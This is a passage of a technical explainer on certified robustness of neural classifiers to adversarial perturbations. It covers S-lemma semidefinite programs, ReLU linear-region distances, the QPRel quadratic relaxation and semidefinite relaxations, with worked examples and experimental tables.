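The trained prototypes have the highest verified accuracy, but they may not be the most robust classifier. The upper limits for both neural networks are above 73.0%, and the networks' true values could lie anywhere between their verified accuracies and those limits. GLVQ's developers used the looser triangle-inequality bound and proved only 34.4% at this radius, about half of the model's true figure.

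### Classifiers with a quadratic margin

Suppose the margin against class $j$ is a quadratic function, $f(x) = x^\top A x + 2b^\top x + c$. The matrix $A$ may have negative eigenvalues, so the region where $f(x) \le 0$ need not be convex. A network with one hidden layer has such a margin if its activation function is a quadratic polynomial. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) uses $0.09t^2 + 0.5t + 0.47$ to approximate the ReLU. The hidden neurons affect the margin only through $A$, $b$ and $c$, however many there are.

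The squared distance to class $j$ is the largest number $s$ for which

$$f(x) \le 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 \ge s.$$

One way to prove this implication is to find a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 - s + \lambda f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If such a multiplier exists, the implication holds by weak duality. The S-lemma, which *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states for general quadratics, gives the converse when $f$ is negative somewhere. The best Lagrangian bound therefore equals the true distance.

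What remains is to check that a quadratic function is nowhere negative. This is the case exactly when the matrix of its coefficients has no negative eigenvalue, that is, when it is positive semidefinite:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I + \lambda A & \lambda b - \hat{x} \\ (\lambda b - \hat{x})^\top & \|\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda c - s \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

Maximising $s$ over the numbers $s$ and $\lambda \ge 0$ under this condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex program in which a matrix that depends linearly on the variables must be positive semidefinite. Its optimal value is $d_j^2$.

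#### A worked example

Let $\hat{x} = (0, 0)$ and let the margin be $f(x) = 4 - x_1^2 - 4x_2^2$, so the decision changes where $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 \ge 4$. The inputs that keep the current class fill an ellipse with semi-axes 2 and 1. The region where the decision changes surrounds this ellipse, so it is not convex. Its nearest points to $\hat{x}$ are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so the true distance is 1.

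The Lagrangian, with the squared length as the objective, is

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \lambda(4 - x_1^2 - 4x_2^2) = (1 - \lambda)x_1^2 + (1 - 4\lambda)x_2^2 + 4\lambda.$$

If $\lambda > \tfrac14$, the coefficient of $x_2^2$ is negative and the minimum is $-\infty$. If $\lambda \le \tfrac14$, the minimum is $4\lambda$. The best bound on the squared distance is therefore $4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 1$, which is exact. The SDP gives the same bound, since its matrix is diagonal with entries $1 - \lambda$, $1 - 4\lambda$ and $4\lambda - s$.

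The distance can be computed exactly because the possible pairs of squared length and margin form a convex set, even though the problem is not convex in the input space. Let $p = x_1^2$ and $q = x_2^2$, so the squared length is $p + q$ and the margin is $4 - p - 4q$. Since $p$ and $q$ can be any nonnegative numbers, the pairs $(p + q,\ 4 - p - 4q)$ fill a wedge with its tip at $(0, 4)$. The wedge is convex, so finding its point of smallest squared length with a margin of at most zero is an easy problem in the plane. For inputs with at least two coordinates, the corresponding set is convex for every quadratic margin.

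#### Several classes, and classifiers with no boundary

The S-lemma allows only one quadratic constraint. Having several classes adds more, because no third class may score higher than the two tied at the nearest boundary point. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, proved that these extra constraints can be dropped for every continuous classifier. If a third class scores higher at the point where class $j$ ties with the predicted class, then the third class must have tied with the predicted class earlier on the straight path from $\hat{x}$, so its distance is smaller. One SDP per rival class is therefore enough.

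The requirement that $f$ be negative somewhere can fail in practice. Kuelbs and colleagues trained networks on a small medical data set to withstand perturbations up to a chosen radius, and used the exact distance to study the effect. As the radius grew to about 1.5, the average distance of correctly classified examples from the boundary increased, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Beyond a radius of 2.3, the network gave every input the same label, so there was no boundary and the SDP was unbounded.

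### ReLU networks near one input

A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches between passing its input on and returning zero. If no neuron's input is exactly zero at $\hat{x}$, none switches close to $\hat{x}$. The input to hidden neuron $k$ is then $v_k^\top x + a_k$, and the margin against class $j$ has a constant gradient $g_j$. Neuron $k$ does not switch as long as $x$ stays on one side of a hyperplane, so the points $x$ for which none switches form a polytope with at most one face per hidden neuron.

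Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compare two distances:

$$d_{\text{edge}} = \min_k \frac{|v_k^\top \hat{x} + a_k|}{\|v_k\|}, \qquad d_{\text{plane}} = \min_{j} \frac{m_j(\hat{x})}{\|g_j\|}.$$

$d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the polytope, and $d_{\text{plane}}$ is the distance at which the decision changes according to the linear formula. If $d_{\text{plane}} \le d_{\text{edge}}$, the formula is valid up to that point and no closer input can change the decision, so $d_{\text{plane}}$ is the exact minimal distance. Otherwise, the decision is stable up to the edge, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is a lower bound on the minimal distance.

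Both outcomes occur in the one-neuron example, where the decision changes when $\text{ReLU}(x) \ge 1$. At $\hat{x} = 0.6$, the linear formula gives a distance of 0.4, which is exact because the neuron does not switch until distance 0.6. At $\hat{x} = -3$, the neuron is off and the margin is constant, so the formula predicts no change. The edge of the linear region is at distance 3, which is only a lower bound on the true distance of 4. The ReLU's steepest slope gives a weaker lower bound of 1.

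The calculation requires no optimisation, but for ordinary networks it does not give the exact distance at most inputs, because the edge of the input's polytope is usually too close. With a thousand hidden neurons, that edge is the nearest of a thousand hyperplanes. Croce and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss for images close to the edge of their polytope or to the decision boundary. For fully connected networks, the table shows the share of test images where the calculation gives the exact distance.

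| Data | Hidden layers | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1 | 0.37% | 11.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| German traffic signs | 1 | 1.12% | over 99% |
| German traffic signs | 10 | 0.14% | 94.9% |

On traffic signs, the penalty did not raise test error much. The error fell from 12.3% to 11.2% for the one-layer network and rose from 11.3% to 12.8% for the ten-layer network. For convolutional networks, the share of exact distances was zero or close to zero on all three data sets, with or without the penalty.

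Exact distances, where available, can be used to test other methods. On the one-layer traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues compared them with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, then regarded as one of the strongest for Euclidean perturbations. The attack's perturbations were at least 10% longer than the exact distance for 18.5% of the test images and at least 20% longer for 9%. The attack took 16,327 seconds, and the linear-region method took 1,701. The lower bounds from the convex relaxation behind COAP were much closer, with the exact distances on average only 0.6% longer. However, these inputs favour a relaxation because no neuron switches on or off between the input and the decision boundary.

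If the edge of the polytope is closer than the decision boundary, the search can continue into the neighbouring polytopes. The algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* finds the exact distance this way. At every stage, the distance to the nearest face still on its list is a certified lower bound, so a user can stop early and keep that bound. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) describes a faster variant for a fixed radius. It visits every polytope that might lie within the radius, but it measures distances to whole hyperplanes instead of the faces themselves, so it can end without either a proof or an adversarial example.

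### Why additional layers remove the exactness

Prototypes in the input space classify complicated images poorly, and the GLVQ model reached only 48.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Voráček and Hein reached 80.3% by passing each image $x$ through a fixed neural network and placing the prototypes among its outputs, called features and written $\phi(x)$. The squared terms still cancel, but the resulting inequality is linear in $\phi(x)$ and no longer in $x$. The region where a rival wins is a polyhedron in feature space, and its nearest point may not be the features of any image.

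Requiring a feature vector to come from an actual image is intractable. Voráček and Hein required only that the features be nonnegative and that certain groups of them have a fixed length, which gave lower bounds on the distance between features. These bounds do not apply to distances in pixels. When they attacked the images directly, perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5 reduced accuracy to 5%.

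The S-lemma argument for quadratic margins can fail when the network has a second layer. Suppose a network squares its single input, and the decision changes when $x^2 \ge 1$. At $\hat{x} = 0$ the Lagrangian is $x^2 + \lambda(1 - x^2)$, which equals 1 for $\lambda = 1$, so the bound is exact. If a second layer squares the result, and the decision changes when $x^4 \ge 1$, the true distance is still 1. But $x^2 + \lambda(1 - x^4)$ is unbounded below for every $\lambda > 0$, so the best bound is 0.

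One can keep the constraints quadratic by treating the middle value $y = x^2$ as a variable of its own. The Lagrangian then has a multiplier $\mu$ for this equation:

$$x^2 + \mu(y - x^2) + \lambda(1 - y^2).$$

The Lagrangian is still unbounded below in $y$ for every $\lambda > 0$, so the bound remains 0. There are now two quadratic constraints, but the S-lemma covers only one. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) studies the further conditions under which the lemma extends to several constraints.

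Alexandr and colleagues measured how quickly the exact problem grows with depth. The nearest boundary point is always a critical point, where the line from $\hat{x}$ meets the boundary at a right angle. Their method finds every real and complex solution of the equations for these points and keeps the nearest real one. For a network with three inputs and quadratic activations, one hidden layer of three neurons gives 6 solutions, hidden layers of three and two neurons give 36, and hidden layers of three, three and two neurons give 328.

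In a ReLU network, the linear formula near $\hat{x}$ remains correct at any depth, but each added neuron can cut the polytope again, so the region where the formula applies can only shrink. Writing the network with quadratic constraints does not avoid the difficulty, because the S-lemma would then have to handle one equality per hidden neuron.

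## How does the quadratic programming relaxation of a ReLU network work?

In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron adds one non-convex equality to the minimal-distance problem. In 2022 Kuvshinov and Günnemann published a QP relaxation, QPRel, that drops these equalities and instead adds a penalty to the squared distance when they are violated. If the penalty weight is small enough, the result is a convex quadratic program with linear constraints, and the square root of its optimal value is a certified lower bound on the smallest perturbation.

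### The ReLU as a complementarity condition

For a ReLU with input $t$ and output $z$, the three conditions from the first section are $z \ge 0$, $z \ge t$ and $z(z - t) = 0$. Conditions that require two nonnegative factors to have a product of zero are called complementarity constraints.

The conditions describe the ReLU exactly, and *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a small convex problem. $\text{ReLU}(t)$ is the nonnegative number closest to $t$, so it minimises $\tfrac12(z - t)^2$ subject to $z \ge 0$. At the minimum, the slope $z - t$ equals the constraint's multiplier $q$. This multiplier cannot be negative, and it is zero unless $z = 0$, so $q \ge 0$ and $qz = 0$. Replacing $q$ with $z - t$ gives the three conditions.

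The kind of bound a method produces depends on whether it keeps the product condition. Li and colleagues keep it and search for a local solution of the fixed-radius problem. Any point that satisfies all the conditions comes from running the network on some input, so its margin is an upper bound on the smallest margin within the radius. If that margin is negative, the input is an adversarial example. A lower bound requires relaxing the product condition. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, relaxed it for the fixed-radius problem with an SDP. QPRel relaxes it for the minimal-distance problem, using only a QP.

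### Turning the equality into a penalty

For a network with $H$ hidden layers and a rival class $j$, QPRel solves

$$\min_{x^0, \dots, x^H} \; \|x^0 - \hat{x}\|^2 + \sum_{l=1}^{H} \lambda_l\, (x^l)^\top \left(x^l - W^l x^{l-1} - b^l\right)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad m_j \le 0, \qquad x^l \ge W^l x^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad x^l \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } l.$$

The variables are the input $x^0$ and the outputs of all hidden neurons. The margin $m_j$ is linear in $x^H$, so all the constraints are linear. The penalty in the objective, which Kuvshinov and Günnemann call the propagation gap, sums the products $z(z - t)$ over all neurons, with one multiplier $\lambda_l \ge 0$ for each layer.

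By weak duality, the optimal value is at most $d_j^2$, because the penalty is zero at the nearest boundary point when the neurons take the values the network computes there.

In the linear example of the second section, the Lagrangian bound rose and then fell as the multiplier grew. QPRel's bound never falls as $\lambda_l$ grows, because the program keeps the linear constraints, which make every product nonnegative. Increasing $\lambda_l$ therefore never lowers the objective at any feasible point, so it cannot lower the minimum.

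If the penalty is zero at the solution and all the multipliers are positive, the neuron values are those the network computes from $x^0$, so $x^0$ lies on the decision boundary and the bound is exact.

This suggests making the multipliers as large as possible, but convexity limits their size. Each product contains a cross term between two layers, which curves downwards in some directions, and the objective stays convex only as long as the squared terms outweigh these cross terms.

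### The one-neuron example

In the one-neuron example, the input is $\hat{x} = -a$ and the decision changes when $\text{ReLU}(x) \ge 1$, so the true distance is $1 + a$. QPRel becomes

$$\min_{x, z} \; (x + a)^2 + \lambda z(z - x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge x, \quad z \ge 1.$$

The Hessian of the objective is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -\lambda \\ -\lambda & 2\lambda \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $4\lambda - \lambda^2$, so the objective is convex exactly when $0 \le \lambda \le 4$.

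At the optimum $z = 1$, because increasing $z$ only adds to the penalty. The remaining problem is to minimise $(x + a)^2 + \lambda(1 - x)$ over $x \le 1$. Without the limit on $x$, the minimiser is $x = \lambda/2 - a$. If this is below 1, the optimal value is $\lambda(1 + a) - \lambda^2/4$. Otherwise the minimiser is $x = 1$, the penalty is zero, and the bound is exact. The bound is therefore exact only if $\lambda \ge 2(1 + a)$, and because $\lambda$ is capped at 4, this is possible only for $a \le 1$.

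With $\lambda = 4$ and $a \ge 1$, the optimal value is $4a$ and the certificate is $2\sqrt{a}$. With $\lambda = 2$, the certificate is $\sqrt{1 + 2a}$ for every $a$.

| $a$ | True distance | Certificate, $\lambda = 2$ | Certificate, $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.65 | 3.46 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.36 | 6 |

At $a = 3$, the relaxation gives 12 instead of 16. Its solution moves the input from $-3$ only to $-1$, where the real neuron would still return 0 but the relaxed neuron returns 1. The squared distance moved is $2^2 = 4$ and the penalty is $4 \cdot 1 \cdot (1 + 1) = 8$. For larger $a$ the input still moves by 2, and the rest of the total comes from the penalty. The penalty grows only linearly with $a$, while the true squared distance grows quadratically, so the certificate is a shrinking fraction of the true distance. It is still better than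 the rate-of-change bound, which is 1 for every $a$.

A multiplier above 4 would still give a valid lower bound, since validity does not depend on convexity. With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 8$ the minimum is 16, so the bound is exact. One can find this minimum by hand for a single neuron, but a large network would need a solver that guarantees the global minimum of a non-convex program.

### How large the multipliers can be in a network

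For one hidden layer with weight matrix $W$, completing the square in the quadratic part of the objective gives

$$\|x^0\|^2 - \lambda (x^1)^\top W x^0 + \lambda \|x^1\|^2 = \|x^0\|^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\|W x^0\|^2 + \lambda \left\|x^1 - \tfrac12 W x^0\right\|^2.$$

The last term vanishes when $x^1 = \tfrac12 W x^0$, and $\|W x^0\|$ can be as large as $\|W\|\,\|x^0\|$. The expression is therefore nonnegative everywhere exactly when $\lambda \le 4/\|W\|^2$. For a single neuron of weight 1, this bound is the cap of 4.

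With more layers, the squared term of each hidden layer except the last has to offset two cross terms, one with the layer below and one with the layer above. Kuvshinov and Günnemann derive two conditions, both with $\lambda_0 = 1$. The objective is certainly convex if

$$\lambda_1 \le \frac{2}{\|W^1\|^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_l \le \frac{\lambda_{l-1}}{\|W^l\|^2} \quad \text{for } l \ge 2,$$

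and it can be convex only if

$$\lambda_l \le \frac{4\lambda_{l-1}}{\|W^l\|^2} \quad \text{for every } l.$$

The proof of the sufficient condition splits each hidden layer's squared term in half, using one half for each cross term. The necessary condition comes from examining one cross term at a time, as though the full squared term were available for it. The gap between the two conditions grows quickly with depth. If all eight layers of a network have $\|W^l\| = 1$, the sufficient condition allows $\lambda_8 = 2$, while the necessary one allows values up to $4^8 = 65{,}536$.

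Kuvshinov and Günnemann therefore run a binary search between the two sets of multipliers for the largest ones that keep the objective convex. At each step they test whether the Hessian is positive semidefinite, using a standard matrix factorisation that takes little time compared with solving the QPs. The Hessian depends on the weights and multipliers but not on $\hat{x}$ or the rival class, so one search works for every input. *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, by Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, relaxes the same conditions but optimises the multipliers separately for every input, rival class and radius.

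Dvijotham and colleagues also give each neuron its own multiplier, which can make a large difference to the certificate. Take the one-neuron problem at $a = 1$, where QPRel is exact, and add a second input with value 0 and a second neuron that receives it with weight 10. The new neuron has no influence on the scores, so the true distance is still 2. But $\|W\|$ is now 10, so the shared multiplier cannot exceed 0.04, and the certificate falls to 0.28. With separate multipliers, the first neuron's multiplier could stay at 4.

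### What a second layer does to the bound

A second ReLU placed directly after the first changes nothing in the network's output, because the first output is never negative. It does change the relaxation. Let $z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $z_2 = \text{ReLU}(z_1)$, with the decision changing when $z_2 \ge 1$. The objective is

$$(x + a)^2 + \lambda_1 z_1(z_1 - x) + \lambda_2 z_2(z_2 - z_1),$$

which is convex exactly when $\lambda_2 \le \lambda_1(4 - \lambda_1)$. The two multipliers now compete. With $\lambda_1 = 4$, its best value for a single ReLU, $\lambda_2$ has to be zero. The largest possible $\lambda_2$ is 4, and it requires $\lambda_1 = 2$.

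At $a = 1$, the sufficient condition gives $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 2$ and a certificate of 1.41. The best convex choice is about $\lambda_1 = 2.59$ and $\lambda_2 = 3.66$, which gives 1.83. With only one ReLU, the certificate was exactly 2.

For inputs farther from the boundary, the loss is much larger. The point $x = -a$, $z_1 = 0$, $z_2 = 1$ satisfies all the linear constraints without moving the input. Its objective value is just the second-layer penalty, $\lambda_2 \cdot 1 \cdot (1 - 0) = \lambda_2$, which is at most 4, so the certificate cannot exceed 2 however large $a$ is. At $a = 9$, the certificate with one ReLU was 6, and the true distance is 10.

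Kuvshinov and Günnemann prove that the best multipliers that keep the problem convex give the same value as the Lagrange dual of the original problem, in which the linear constraints get multipliers too. They also give an upper limit on how much better multipliers could increase the squared bound. This limit is the propagation gap of the solution already found, computed with the difference between the necessary condition's limits and the multipliers in use. It can be very loose. In the two-ReLU example at $a = 1$ with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 2$, the limit is 14, while the largest possible gain is 1.34.

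### Tightening the program with pre-activation bounds

The weak point in the two-ReLU example is that the second neuron can return 1 when its input is 0. Pre-activation bounds can rule this out. Suppose the input $t$ of a ReLU is known to lie between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$. The output then lies on or below the straight line from $(\ell, 0)$ to $(u, u)$:

$$z \le \frac{u\,(t - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

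Together with $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge t$, this inequality confines $(t, z)$ to a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph for $t$ between $\ell$ and $u$. If $\ell$ and $u$ have the same sign, the neuron is always active or always inactive, so its output is a linear function of its input. All the new constraints are linear, so the program remains a convex QP.

Pre-activation bounds hold only within some radius $\gamma$ of $\hat{x}$, but the distance to the decision boundary is unknown. Kuvshinov and Günnemann therefore assume a value for $\gamma$, compute the bounds for it, and solve the QP with those bounds as added constraints. Let $d_{\text{qp}}(\gamma)$ be the square root of the optimal value, or infinity if no point satisfies the constraints. Although $d_{\text{qp}}(\gamma)$ may be larger than the true distance, the smaller of $\gamma$ and $d_{\text{qp}}(\gamma)$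 is always a valid certificate. If the true distance is at most $\gamma$, the nearest boundary point satisfies the added constraints, so $d_{\text{qp}}(\gamma)$ is a lower bound. Otherwise, $\gamma$ is a lower bound.

In the one-neuron example with $a = 3$, the input lies between $-3 - \gamma$ and $-3 + \gamma$. The results for $\lambda = 4$ are as follows.

| Assumed radius $\gamma$ | $d_{\text{qp}}(\gamma)$ | Certificate |
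|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Infinite | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.2 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| 6 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

At $\gamma = 3.5$ the neuron's output cannot exceed 0.5, so it never reaches 1, which proves that the decision is stable up to 3.5. At $\gamma = 6$ the triangle is so large that it has no effect. The best radius is the one at which the two numbers are equal, and here it gives the exact distance.

Kuvshinov and Günnemann prove that $d_{\text{qp}}(\gamma)$ never increases with $\gamma$ if the pre-activation bounds only widen as the radius grows. They can therefore find the meeting point by binary search, solving one QP at each step. The plain version, without pre-activation bounds, has the advantage of needing no search over radii.

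The added constraints also fix the two-ReLU example. The second neuron's input is the output of the first, so it is at least 0. The second neuron therefore never switches, and the constraints force $z_2 = z_1$. In larger networks, the pre-activation bounds come from relaxations and become looser from layer to layer, so some gap usually remains.

Many verifiers use only the triangles, in a linear program without a penalty. Setting every $\lambda_l$ to zero in QPRel gives the distance to the boundary under this triangle relaxation, which proves robustness at radius $\gamma$ exactly when that distance exceeds $\gamma$. The penalty never lowers the optimal value, so QPRel proves robustness at every radius where a method that relies on the same triangles does. This may not hold for a method whose pre-activation bounds are tighter than those used in QPRel.

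### Experiments on image classifiers

Kuvshinov and Günnemann compared QPRel with CROWN and with ConvAdv, the linear relaxation behind the COAP training method. They took their pre-activation bounds from ConvAdv. The networks were small, with either two, four or eight fully connected hidden layers of at most 50 neurons each, or two convolutional layers followed by a hidden layer of 100 neurons. The "robust" versions were trained with COAP at a radius of 1.58. For each network, they used only the images it classified correctly out of 120 training images, which left between 75 and 120 on MNIST. The table shows the mean certificates on MNIST. The CROWN implementation did not support convolutional layers.

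| Network | QPRel | CROWN | ConvAdv | QPRel without pre-activation bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 2 layers, robust | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 4 layers | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 4 layers, robust | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.46 | 0.69 |
| 8 layers | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 8 layers, robust | 1.78 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| Convolutional | 0.13 | – | 0.06 | 0.01 |
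| Convolutional, robust | 1.57 | – | 1.37 | 0.02 |

QPRel had the highest mean on every network, but its lead shrank with depth. On networks with standard training, its mean was about 50% higher than CROWN's at two layers and only a few percent higher at eight. But on the robust four-layer network, CROWN could prove a radius of 1.77 for half of the images, compared with 1.69 for QPRel and 1.65 for ConvAdv, which shares QPRel's pre-activation bounds.

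Without pre-activation bounds, QPRel deteriorates sharply as layers are added. The mean for the robust eight-layer network fell from 1.78 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 2.03 to 0.10 on Fashion-MNIST. Kuvshinov and Günnemann suggest that the multipliers of the last layers become so small that a large violation there is barely penalized, as in the two-ReLU example. Across both data sets, QPRel without the bounds beat CROWN on only one of the twelve fully connected networks, the two-layer MNIST network with standard training. Most of QPRel's success on deeper networks therefore depends on the triangle constraints.

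The comparison contains only lower bounds, so it ranks the methods but does not show how close their bounds are to the true distance. The robust networks were also rather inaccurate. The eight-layer one classified 75% of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with 96% after standard training.

QPRel also takes longer. The mean times per MNIST image, on four processor cores, were as follows.

| Network | QPRel | CROWN | ConvAdv |
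|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.2 s | 0.09 s | 0.8 s |
| 8 layers | 6.1 s | 0.6 s | 13.9 s |
| Convolutional | 2,370 s | – | 143 s |
| Convolutional, robust | 215 s | – | 49 s |

The 40 minutes needed for each image on the convolutional network made larger networks impractical. These results are from 2022, and CROWN has had several successors since, up to the affine-image method that Chiu and colleagues published in November 2026.

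### Why the method suits Euclidean distance

Like the curvature certificate, QPRel relies on the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation to offset downward curvature, which in QPRel comes from the cross terms. The largest change to any single input value does not provide this offset. To minimise that change instead, we add a variable $m$ with the constraints $(x_i^0 - \hat{x}_i)^2 \le m$ for every input value $i$, and minimise $m$ plus the penalty. This objective is linear in $m$ and has no squared term in the input. If $x^1 = \tfrac12 W^1 x^0$ and all later layers are zero, its quadratic part is $-\tfrac14 \lambda_1 \|W^1 x^0\|^2$. This is negative for any positive $\lambda_1$ unless $W^1 x^0 = 0$, so no positive $\lambda_1$ gives a convex program.

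Kuvshinov and Günnemann restore the curvature by adding the term

$$\mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left((x_i^0 - \hat{x}_i)^2 - m\right)$$

to the objective, where $n$ is the number of input values. The constraints make this term zero or negative, so the result is still a lower bound. But $\mu$ can be at most $1/n$, because otherwise the program could lower its value without limit by increasing $m$. The conditions on the multipliers now start from $\lambda_0 = \mu$ instead of 1. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Kuvshinov and Günnemann set $\mu = 1/(2n)$, so every limit on the multipliers is 1,568 times smaller than in the Euclidean case.

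The loss is easy to see when $\mu = 1/n$. Then $m$ cancels from the objective, leaving the average squared change plus the penalty. This is the Euclidean objective divided by $n$, so the certificate is the Euclidean certificate divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $\sqrt{n} = 28$ for MNIST. This is the standard conversion between the two measures, since changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ gives a Euclidean length of at most $28\varepsilon$. The conversion is exact only if the nearest boundary point in Euclidean distance changes every pixel by the same amount.

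The next table gives mean certificates for the robust MNIST networks under both measures. Each network was trained for the measure used to certify it, so certificate sizes are comparable between the two methods within a measure, but not across measures.

| Network | QPRel, Euclidean | CROWN, Euclidean | QPRel, largest change | CROWN, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, robust | 1.77 | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
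| 4 layers, robust | 1.67 | 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 8 layers, robust | 1.78 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

QPRel uses the same kind of triangles as before, but it loses its advantage over them because the program no longer minimises the true distance. On the two-layer network with standard training, it still did slightly better than CROWN, proving a radius of 0.014 rather than 0.011 for half of the images.

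Kuvshinov and Günnemann also ran the SDP relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues on the two-layer networks, using the largest-change measure. The radius it proved for half of the images was 0.024 on the standard network and 0.165 on the robust one, compared with 0.014 and 0.048 for QPRel. The SDP took about 5,100 and 5,400 seconds per image, even though they stopped its solver early, while QPRel took about five seconds.

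## How does the semidefinite relaxation work, and what does it cost?

The semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, which makes the ReLU equalities linear. Its bound on the minimal distance is at least as good as the one from the quadratic program in the previous section. But the matrix it optimises over has one row and one column for every input value and every hidden neuron, so standard solvers can handle only small networks.

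### Replacing products with matrix entries

Let $g = (1, x^0, x^1, \dots, x^H)$ be the vector containing the number 1, the input values and the outputs of all hidden neurons, and let $G = gg^\top$ be the matrix of all products of two entries of $g$. The first column of $G$ contains the variables, because each is multiplied by 1. The other columns contain their squares and cross products.

The minimal-distance problem contains no products of more than two variables, so its objective and all its constraints are linear in the entries of $G$. For a single ReLU with input $x$ and output $z$,

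$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x & z \\ x & X & Y \\ z & Y & Z \end{pmatrix},$$

where $X$ stands for $x^2$, $Y$ for $xz$ and $Z$ for $z^2$. The equality $z(z - x) = 0$ becomes $Z = Y$, and the squared distance $(x - \hat{x})^2$ becomes $X - 2\hat{x}x + \hat{x}^2$. In a network, the input to a neuron is a weighted sum of other variables, so its product with the neuron's output is a weighted sum of entries of $G$.

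A symmetric matrix $G$ can be written as $gg^\top$, where the first entry of $g$ is 1, exactly when $G$ is positive semidefinite, has rank one and has 1 as its top-left entry. Positive semidefinite means that $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently that $v^\top G v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. The matrix $gg^\top$ satisfies this condition because $v^\top gg^\top v = (g^\top v)^2$. Rank one means that all columns are multiples of a single nonzero column.

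With all three conditions, the new problem is equivalent to the original. The positive semidefinite condition is convex, since the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. The rank condition is not convex, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. All the non-convexity of the ReLUs is now in the condition $\text{rank}(G) = 1$. Dropping this condition leaves a semidefinite program, and the square root of its optimal value is a certified lower bound on the distance.

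Raghunathan and colleagues introduced this relaxation in 2018 for the fixed-radius problem, with perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel. They noted that it also covers Euclidean perturbations, because a limit on Euclidean length is a quadratic constraint on the input. Zhang applied it to the minimal Euclidean distance in 2020. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) applied it to the fixed-radius problem with Euclidean length and introduced a way to solve it with much less computation.

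### Reading the relaxed input as a random variable

If $x$ and $z$ are random numbers instead of fixed ones, their means, mean squares and mean product form a positive semidefinite matrix with a leading 1, which has rank one when $x$ and $z$ do not vary. Conversely, every positive semidefinite matrix with a leading 1 comes from some random pair, for example a normally distributed one. Dropping the rank condition therefore has the same effect as letting the input and the neuron values be random and imposing each constraint only on average.

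The objective becomes the mean squared distance from $\hat{x}$, which is the squared distance from $\hat{x}$ to the mean input plus the variance of the input. Variance therefore adds to the cost, but it also lets a neuron return more than it should. If the input to a ReLU has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the largest mean output that the relaxation allows is

$$\tfrac12\left(m + \sqrt{m^2 + v}\right).$$

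With $v = 0$ this is $\tfrac12(m + |m|)$, which is exactly $\text{ReLU}(m)$. With any positive variance it is larger.

The formula follows from a geometric picture given by Raghunathan and colleagues. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors, one for each row. The vector for the number 1 has length 1 and defines the vertical direction. The height of any other vector is the mean of its variable, and the length of its horizontal part is the standard deviation. The equality $Z = Y$ makes the vector for $z$ perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for $z$ and $x$, so the vector for $z$ ends on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the end of the vector for $x$. This sphere has its centre at height $m/2$ and radius $\tfrac12\sqrt{m^2 + v}$, so its highest point is at the height given by the formula.

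In the one-neuron example with $a = 9$, the input is $-9$ and the neuron has to return 1. The relaxed neuron can do so as soon as $v \ge 4(1 - m)$, so the program minimises

$$(m + 9)^2 + 4(1 - m),$$

and the minimum is at $m = -7$ and $v = 32$. The optimal value is $4 + 32 = 36$, so the certificate is 6, although the true distance is 10. The mean input has moved by only 2, and variance makes up the rest of the total.

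One random input that fits these numbers takes the values $-1.34$ and $-12.66$ with equal probability. The relaxed neuron returns $3.83$ for the first and $-1.83$ for the second, while a real ReLU would return zero for both. The mean output is 1, as required, and the relaxation allows the negative output because it constrains only the mean to be nonnegative. The product $z(z - x)$ is $19.8$ for the first value and $-19.8$ for the second, so its mean is zero.

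### Why the bound is at least as good as the quadratic program's

The quadratic program QPRel also gave a certificate of 6 in this example, with the input moved to $-7$ and a penalty of 32. A short argument connecting the two relaxations explains why the certificates agree.

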